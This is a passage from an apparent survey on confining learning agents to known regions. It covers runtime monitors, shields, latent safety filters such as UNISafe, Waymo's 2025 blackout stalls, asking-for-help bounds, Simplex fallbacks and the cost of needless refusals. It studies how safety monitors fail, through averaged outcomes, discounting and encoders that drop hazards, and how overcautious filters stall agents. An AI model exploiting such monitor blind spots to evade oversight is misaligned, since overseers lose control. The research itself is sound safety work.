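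Only the prediction monitor protects the tank against a sudden deviation, and it requires a limit on the deviation's size. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit. Within the limit, the guarantee is strong because a theorem prover derives the monitors together with a proof that they are correct. Checking the monitors at runtime takes only simple arithmetic.

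The model monitor makes the same comparison as a one-step prediction error, but it takes its tolerance from the verified model instead of a calibration set. Unlike a novelty detector, which tests whether an input resembles familiar ones, the monitor directly tests whether the proof still applies. It could therefore react to the slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's simulation, but only after the first slip.

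Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use these monitors to control a learning agent. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise, it may choose any action. They prove that, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses, every state it reaches is safe as long as the model describes the environment accurately.

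They tested the method on a simple cruise control, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from each of 12,848 starting states. The ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them and the monitored one from none. But the monitored car braked too much and lost the car in front from 12,375 starting states. It followed properly from only 473, which was still better than the ordinary learner's 72. The proof covers only crashes, not whether the car keeps up.

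In a second test, a disturbance that the model did not allow for moved the two cars closer together on 5% of steps. The monitored learner crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while the ordinary learner still crashed from more than 10,000. Rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model made little difference when disturbances were rare, but reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when disturbances occurred on half of all steps.

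Fulton and Platzer release the agent from the shield as soon as the model fails, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. The same problem arises when a confined agent ends up outside its region, so its engineers need to decide separately what it should do there.

All of these shields start from hand-written rules or equations. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that a full model is often unavailable when engineers design the system, and that a single model cautious enough for every condition may make the agent too cautious. For a robot that works from camera images, nobody can write down the equations of the latent state.

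### Learning which latent states are doomed

The deletion algorithm goes through the states one by one, which is impossible when a state is a list of hundreds of numbers. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a neural network to approximate the result. In one task, a robot must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. If the robot pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down or turns the bag, so the failure is unavoidable before any camera image shows it.

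The method uses a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from s onwards if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. Suppose ℓ is 1 in permitted states and −1 in all others, and each action has only one possible outcome. If we start with V = ℓ and apply the equation repeatedly, a permitted state turns negative in the same round that the deletion algorithm would delete it.

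In a latent safety filter, a classifier trained on labelled images computes ℓ, and the world model predicts the next latent state. Reinforcement learning on imagined runs then produces an approximation of V and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest V. When the robot is about to enter a state with negative V, the safety policy takes over from the task policy. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

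The learned version is weaker than the deletion algorithm in several ways. When the world model predicts random outcomes, Nakamura and colleagues use the average of V over those outcomes. In the three-state example, with a margin of −1 for the unknown state, the value of C is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

This is positive, so the filter keeps C and allows the move from B to C every time, despite the 10% chance of an exit. The paper mentions using the worst of N sampled outcomes instead. With ten samples, the exit would show up in 65% of evaluations, but a one-in-a-million exit would almost never appear.

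Training also requires a discount factor γ to make the calculation converge, and the equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

Discounting makes distant failures look harmless. With a margin of 1 for safe states and −1 for failures, a state from which failure is certain in k steps has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, this is positive once k reaches 69, so a robot that is certain to fail in 69 steps still counts as safe.

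Finally, the filter depends on its world model. Nakamura and colleagues state that even solving the equation perfectly would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their failure set contains only failures that appear in those data. If the model predicts that the courtyard behind the gate is harmless, the filter lets the robot in.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

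To confine the robot, the failure set has to include whatever the robot hasn't explored. Kang and colleagues did this in 2022 with the density of the training data. Let P(s, a) be the density at a state-action pair. Their Lyapunov density model computes

G(s, a) = min over future actions of max_t [ −log P(s_t, a_t) ],

where t = 0 is the current pair. G measures how rare the rarest pair on the agent's best route will be. If the agent takes only actions for which G is at most −log c, it can always continue without going below density c. The formula has the same structure as the safety Bellman equation with the signs reversed. It yields a controlled-invariant set for every density level at once, so engineers can choose c after training.

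In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper with a low threshold, the robot exploited errors in its model and fell over. With a high threshold, it stood still, which kept it close to the data but didn't complete the task. It reached its target with a threshold in between.

How much of the explored region remains also depends on how the system was controlled during the recordings. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. Their random actions were mostly weak, so the resulting data contain few strong corrections. Only a small area near the centre then remains at a high density level, because staying anywhere else requires an uncommon action. When the data come from a noisy stabilising controller instead, strong corrections are common and most of the dense region remains. For the delivery robot, this suggests that recordings should include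 drivers turning back from the edge of the district as well as driving inside it.

The method assumes that each action has only one outcome. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be inaccurate even where data are common. A discount factor weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed probability after 100 steps is only about 3 in a million, even with no learning errors.

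UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues developed, replaces density with the world model's uncertainty u, measured by disagreement among an ensemble of networks. It keeps the labelled failures and adds every transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold ε. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the latent state z looks like a known failure or if the model was too uncertain about the step that led there. With this margin, the safety Bellman equation marks a state as doomed if every route from it leads to a failure or into the unknown. This is the learned counterpart of deleting C.

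Seo and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters with a simulated car whose training data never entered the forbidden zone. With the threshold set by conformal calibration, the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. They then moved the threshold by 0.3 in each direction:

| Threshold | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 96% | 85% |
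| Calibrated | 95% | 93% |
| 0.3 higher | 43% | 98% |

Setting the threshold too low takes away some of the car's freedom, but setting it too high leaves more than half of the danger undetected. Calibration worked well here, but it uses only familiar data, so it can't show how close the threshold is to the point where detection drops. The researchers could measure this drop only because they knew the car's true equations of motion.

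A harder test was the simulated block-pulling task described earlier, in which a robot arm had to remove the middle block of three without making the top one fall. The world model learned from 3,000 runs that included successes and failures. Each method then had 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. The "plain filter" in the table is the latent safety filter without the uncertainty term.

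| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter and had the most successes, but it overrode more than a third of the arm's steps and left more attempts unfinished. The arm also stayed closer to familiar states. The model's average error per run, which served as the study's sign of unfamiliarity, was 43 with UNISafe, 60 with the plain filter and 59 with no filter.

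The filter trained only on successful runs is the closest to pure confinement, because it can detect failures only as unfamiliar states. It did barely better than the plain filter, and a gap of two points in 1,000 attempts could be due to chance. For this task, the arm needed both labelled failures and a limit on uncertainty, because staying near good examples was not enough.

General pessimism was not an adequate substitute for that limit either. The researchers also trained filters with two offline learning methods, CQL and COMBO, which lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without marking any transition as a failure. The arm failed in 33% of attempts with the CQL filter and 41% with the COMBO filter, which overrode 55% of the arm's steps but left the failure rate the same as with no filter.

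For the hardware test, Seo and colleagues used a robot arm that plays Jenga by pulling a block out of a wooden tower and placing it on top. They recorded 720 runs, of which 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 were random movements that didn't touch the tower. A person then steered the arm by remote control while the filter checked each command. UNISafe allowed the careful tilting and pulling the game requires and corrected erratic commands that could have toppled the tower. The plain filter let some of those commands through, and the tower fell.

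They also replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the plain filter. This shows that UNISafe can interrupt a known sequence of mistakes, but it is weaker evidence of how UNISafe would work with a policy that reacts to each correction. In Cao and Bansal's later simulation, UNISafe intervened so often that the arm stalled.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method's guarantees. Conformal calibration gives a statistical guarantee only for the uncertainty detector, and only about false alarms on familiar data. The whole system also depends on a learned value function and a learned safety policy, and it has no guarantee. The world model can be wrong about transitions that the detector correctly passes as familiar. The filter also averages over random outcomes, so it can keep a state like C. The method assumes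 that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it runs. If someone bumps the arm out of the explored region, the safety policy still proposes an action, but it relies on a model that is no longer reliable there.

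## Stopping, falling back or asking for help

A robot still has to do something when a shield refuses its action or a gust of wind pushes it out of the explored region. MOReL's HALT state exists only in the model used for planning. A real robot can stop moving, but stopping is also an action, and its result depends on where the robot is and what happens around it next.

### When stopping is safe

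A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually stop safely by freezing in place. If its brakes hold the joints and it is not gripping anything that could spill or burn, it will be in the same state an hour later. That single state is then a controlled-invariant set. Freezing can still be unsafe, for example when the arm has trapped somebody's hand.

An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, so it can stop only by landing, which takes many more minutes of control. A patient's condition can also get worse while a machine does nothing. If an automated insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, cutting off the insulin could be dangerous, so it is better to return to a fixed rate that a doctor set in advance.

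Whether a car is safe after stopping depends on where it stops, because the traffic around it keeps moving. It can stay at the kerb for hours, but not on a railway crossing. Engineers therefore have to verify being stopped in a particular place like any other state, along with the manoeuvre that leads to it.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls an acceptable stop a "minimal risk condition". A level 4 car must be able to reach one without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argues that the term needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that instead pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, and waits for remote advice arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

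### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car would sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The car waits for their advice, but the staff do not steer it.

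The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours after noon in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals, which fits that percentage. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

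At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. According to SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

In Fortune, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, pointed out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that California often loses power.

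Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests, though some experts had first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. That possibility still matters for design, because a car that needs remote advice to leave an intersection is stuck if the power cut also takes down the network. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

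### Why requests arrive together

Waymo's cars had already encountered dark traffic signals in smaller outages, where the same confirmation checks worked. A novelty detector in each car might have classified every intersection as familiar, because the change was in the number of cars requesting confirmation at the same time.

Suppose 800 cars each ask for help about once an hour, each request takes one minute, and 25 people answer requests. On average, about 13 of the people are busy. If the requests are independent, fewer than one in 100 has to wait for a free person.

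Now suppose that, during a blackout, each car asks for help again after ten minutes of driving. Each request still takes one person only a minute, so the 25 people can answer 25 requests a minute, and each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 32 minutes on average. A car drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 22, so about 550 cars are stationary at any moment.

The safety bound for a single car does not show how many cars will need help at once. In a fleet of 800 cars that each need help 1% of the time, an average of eight need it at once, whether the causes are independent or shared. If the causes are independent, the number will almost never exceed 25, but with one shared cause, all 800 could need help together 1% of the time. Cars in a fleet run the same software with the same alarm threshold, and they share the weather and the power grid, so engineers should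 expect unfamiliar events to affect many of them at once. Stopping may also become less safe, because traffic can pass one stationary car but may not be able to pass five at the same junction.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had created a system for prioritizing problems. SFCTA reported that Waymo would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation above with real numbers.

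California's regulators also changed their rules. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an emergency zone electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. A state law, SB 1246, followed in the autumn. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it sets fines of up to $10,000 for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes and requires local support staff from 2028. A version of the bill on CalMatters' website addresses correlated requests by requiring enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions, though that capacity is of limited use without enough people to answer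 the requests.

The state adopted the DMV rules in April 2026 and began to phase them in, but neither they nor Waymo's fixes prevented another jam on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to see the city's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor, Daniel Lurie, attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars. The letter also mentioned reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. An alert for dark signals could not have helped, because a crowd caused the jam.

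In November 2026, California's regulator ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, in effect confining the fleet to a smaller region. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### A simple controller in reserve

Where neither stopping nor waiting is safe, the system needs a fallback controller that can keep it safe without help. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a simple, verified controller to a complex one that performs well but that nobody can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the set of all states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe.

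The proof then only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller. However badly the complex controller behaves, it can't take the system out of the recoverable region before the switch. For a confined agent, the shield can serve as the monitor. The recoverable region may be much smaller than the largest controlled-invariant set, because it contains only states this particular simple controller can handle.

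The switch has to happen early enough. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at speed v towards the edge of the explored region, d metres ahead, and its simple controller brakes at b metres per second squared. The monitor checks once every Δ seconds, and between checks the complex controller may accelerate at up to a. The monitor can leave the complex controller in charge until the next check only if

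vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the robot may cover before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it may have reached by then. With v = 2, a = b = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the left side is 4.25 metres, although braking at once would take only 2 metres. A novelty detector that triggers at the edge, where d is zero, therefore triggers too late.

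The simple controller also relies on a model of the world. If ice reduces b to 0.2, the robot needs 16.75 metres instead of 4.25, and a monitor still set for dry ground will switch to it too late. The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever caused the alarm. If the camera's encoder can't be trusted in the courtyard, a controller that uses the same encoder is no safer there, but one that brakes on a signal from a laser rangefinder might be. UNISafe's safety policy has this problem, since it uses the same latent states as the filter that activates it.

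Braking suits a delivery robot on a pavement. For an aircraft, the simple controller might hold height and heading until a pilot takes over. The controller could also steer back to known states, as the escape plan in E4 does, if the agent still has a known way back.

### How often an agent has to ask

An agent that asks for help at every step is as safe as its helper but saves the helper no work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm.

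In their setting, the agent receives an input x_t at each of T steps and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m and immediately shows its action for that input. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is how far this product falls short of the mentor's:

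R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t).

In most learning theory, it is enough for the average loss per step to go to zero. Here it isn't, because the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The total regret has to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

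To use those answers for new inputs, the agent needs some link between similar situations. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the agent is in x and copies what the mentor did in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying lowers that chance by at most 0.002.

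Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1. In that case, the mentor may be safe while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

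Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. A wrong guess adds at most 0.00005 to the chance of catastrophe at that step, because local generalization limits the difference between the actions. But about half the guesses are wrong, and over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000. More questions would solve this case. But if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows, the number of sections can be chosen so that its chance of avoiding catastrophe also falls towards zero.

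### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless.

One sufficient condition is that the class of possible mentor policies has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This means that a learner told the right answer after every step can predict the mentor with at most d mistakes, even if an adversary picks the inputs. Some simple classes don't meet this condition. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is below some unknown distance. An adversary can keep choosing gaps between the longest one known to require braking and the shortest one known not to, and each can cause another mistake. This class does have a finite VC dimension, a weaker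 measure of complexity. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a tiny range of gaps.

The algorithm has two parts:

1. A standard learning method, Hedge, keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and uses the weights to propose an action. The agent asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
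2. Before taking the proposed action, the agent looks for the nearest past input at which the mentor took that same action. If it is too far away, the agent asks.

The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the second ensures that each mistake does little harm, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. The second part works much like metric-E3's test for known state-action pairs, except that one demonstration by the mentor replaces repeated tries. The agent doesn't need to know L, only the distance to the nearest relevant example, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution score could supply that distance.

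For inputs made of n numbers, the regret after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and a million steps, these bounds are 0.01 and 10%. With n = 10, they are 0.52 and 72%, and reducing the share of questions to 10% would take 10⁴² steps. Latent states often consist of hundreds of numbers, so the bounds guarantee very little for a robot with a camera. They are upper bounds, though, and an agent might do much better in practice.

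Local generalization can also fail in a latent space. If the encoder maps wet tarmac and black ice to the same point, the distance between them is zero, so for any value of L the inequality holds only if the mentor's action on tarmac is equally safe on ice. Without local generalization, the problem is again impossible to solve, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### One attempt, with no resets

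The 2024 result covers only safety, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. A real robot's actions affect what inputs it gets next, and it also has tasks to complete. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent.

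Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such an agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Some earlier theories avoid this problem by judging the agent only on what it does from its current state onwards, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and compares the rewards each collects on its own path. An agent that enters Hell early has large regret if the mentor would have stayed out.

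The proof has three steps. The first turns a learner that sees every right answer into one that asks for help at random steps. The second adds the distance test, so that the agent also asks in unfamiliar states. The third shows that an algorithm with the resulting safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with the algorithm unchanged. This last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions at once, including ones that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states.

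Under local generalization and the same learnability conditions, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero. The share now shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 10, it is 53% instead of 72% after a million steps, and it reaches 10% after 10²² steps instead of 10⁴².

The paper uses spots on X-rays to illustrate what counts as similar. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would violate local generalization, and a better encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct this encoding itself, but it must recognise unfamiliar states, which novelty detectors often fail to do.

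Both papers also assume that the mentor answers within the same step, but in San Francisco the cars had to wait in the road for their answers. Requests can also come in bursts even when their average rate is low. An agent that has asked nothing for months may ask at every step after the first frost, at the same time as the rest of its fleet.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different route that needs no measure of distance. Their agent starts with a list of possible world models, which may be infinite, and gives each a probability that it updates as it observes the world. It takes the most probable models until their total exceeds a chosen level β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case return among them:

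π = argmax_π min_ν V_ν(π),

where ν ranges over the selected models and V_ν(π) is the expected return of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A shortcut is worth 0.8 in the first model and 0 in the second, while the main road is worth 0.5 in both. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two. The shortcut's worst case is then 0, so the agent takes the main road.

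To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world, and asks for help if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor's policy is worth 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 15%. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, which means that every available policy might be disastrous. Whenever the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action.

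Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help goes to zero. This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could also satisfy it. Safety depends on a separate theorem about events that have never happened before.

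Let E be such an event, for example driving into the courtyard. Take the true world model μ and make a copy, μ_E, that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, both models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can lower the probability of μ_E relative to μ. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps μ_E among the models it considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

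(1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the initial probability of the copy. If this is one in a million and the engineers accept a 1% risk, β must be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the evidence collected in that time raises the probability of both μ and μ_E.

The engineers do not have to describe E or even think of it. MOReL needs a detector to decide which state-action pairs lead to HALT, whereas this agent takes seriously the possibility that any sufficiently simple unprecedented event leads to something equally bad. The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E, so it protects only against catastrophes that the mentor would avoid. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may be able to avoid a disaster but not recognise one in someone else's plan. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action instead of approving the agent's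 choice the way remote staff do when they confirm that a car may go.

The agent is an idealisation, because its list of models has to include the true world and the calculation is intractable for any realistic list. Cohen and Hutter also prove only what happens in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent needs to match the mentor or how often it asks for help before then. A larger β keeps more models that predict disaster under consideration, which makes the agent safer but may also require engineers to help it more often.

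## What confinement costs, and how the region can be enlarged

A confined delivery robot may take a longer route because it has never explored a courtyard that an unconfined robot would cut through. MOReL's hitting-time term bounds this loss, and the bound is larger the sooner the best policy would leave the known states. The robot may also brake on a familiar street where driving on would have been safe, because its filter can't distinguish the situation from a dangerous one. Before the robot makes any deliveries, engineers also have to produce the data and proofs that make states known.

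These drawbacks have different remedies. The robot can take its shortcut only if the region is enlarged, but a better encoder can reduce needless braking without adding states. An unfinished delivery also matters less than an accident because, as Cao and Bansal point out, failures are irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves the robot intact and able to carry on.

### The least a filter must refuse

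In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues measured needless refusals from logged transitions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard. Two logged transitions rarely have exactly the same latent state, so they grouped similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Suppose a log contains 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in three cells:

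| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |

The overlap is 50%, and the single hazard in cell 2 accounts for more than half of it.

If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard, it must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. The proof is short:

1. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards.
2. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1.
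3. It then also refuses all the safe transitions in those cells. Their number divided by the total, Σ_j a_j, is the overlap.

A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum, so the bound is tight. The proof uses only the two labels, so it also applies to confinement if "hazard" means a transition that leads out of the explored region.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition has a cell to itself, the overlap is zero, but the filter has only memorised the log. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it sets no minimum for a filter that can treat transitions in the same cell differently. It also covers only logged hazards, so a filter that accepts none of those may still accept new ones.

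### A ball, a block and three encoders

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze, visible to the camera but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each action consists of five pushes, which the filter can replace with braking. The researchers labeled an action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The log contains 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and about 17% of the actions were hazards.

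The planner's own encoder learned to predict the next latent state without safety labels. A jointly trained version had the same design but also learned to predict the labels. The third encoder learned from the labels alone and produced a separate "safety latent" of 20 numbers for the filter, while the planner kept its own latent of 192 numbers. For each latent, the researchers trained the same kind of small classifier and used conformal calibration to limit missed hazards to 2%. The threshold was the 11th smallest score among 598 held-out hazards.

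| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Tests on pairs of scenes show that the planner's encoder dropped the block from the latent, although the block was in the images. The researchers built 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, blocking a safe action each time, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, allowing a hazardous action each time.

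This filter still met its 2% limit because the limit applies to the average over all hazards. The ball's position and speed reveal most collisions with walls, so most of the misses involved the block. An average miss rate can therefore hide a kind of hazard that the filter cannot detect.

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes, of which 109 had a reachable goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of those goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the safety latent, it also reached 72%, and these collisions fell to 6% and 1%. With the filter on its own latent, the planner rarely hit anything, but in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal it was still short of the goal when time ran out. (In these runs, the filter on the safety latent used a different classifier, which refused 19% of the safe actions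 in the log instead of 16%.)

A reference filter that received the block's exact position from the simulator refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter on the safety latent, so refusals must depend on the quality of the classifiers as well as on lost information. The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, while a planner chooses its actions deliberately, so the 2% limit may not hold for the planner.

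### The price of a lower miss rate

A stricter limit on missed hazards makes the filter refuse more:

| Hazards the filter may miss | Safe actions refused, planner's latent | Safe actions refused, safety latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.5% | 55.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

A poor encoder restricts the agent most in the applications that most need safety. Under a strict limit, the filter has to refuse everything that might be a hazard it can't recognise. The choice of encoder hardly matters under a lenient limit, because the filter is allowed to miss those hazards.

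Stricter limits also require more held-out hazards. With the 598 in this experiment, the strictest possible limit is about 0.17%. A limit of one in a million would require 999,999, which would be almost impossible to collect outside a simulator.

### Would anyone choose the confined system?

If a confined system does much less than an unconfined one, developers and users under competitive pressure may choose the unconfined one. They would then get no protection from the proof, which covers only the confined system.

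Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument in terms of a "safety tax", or alignment tax, which is whatever must be given up to make a system safe, usually performance. For example, AI systems at the level of 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, but building nothing better is not a viable safety plan because the benefits of more advanced systems are too great. They note that provably safe systems may likewise perform too poorly for anyone to use them.

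Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques. Those with a low alignment tax, such as training on human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. The two with the fewest weaknesses have a high tax. One of these is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

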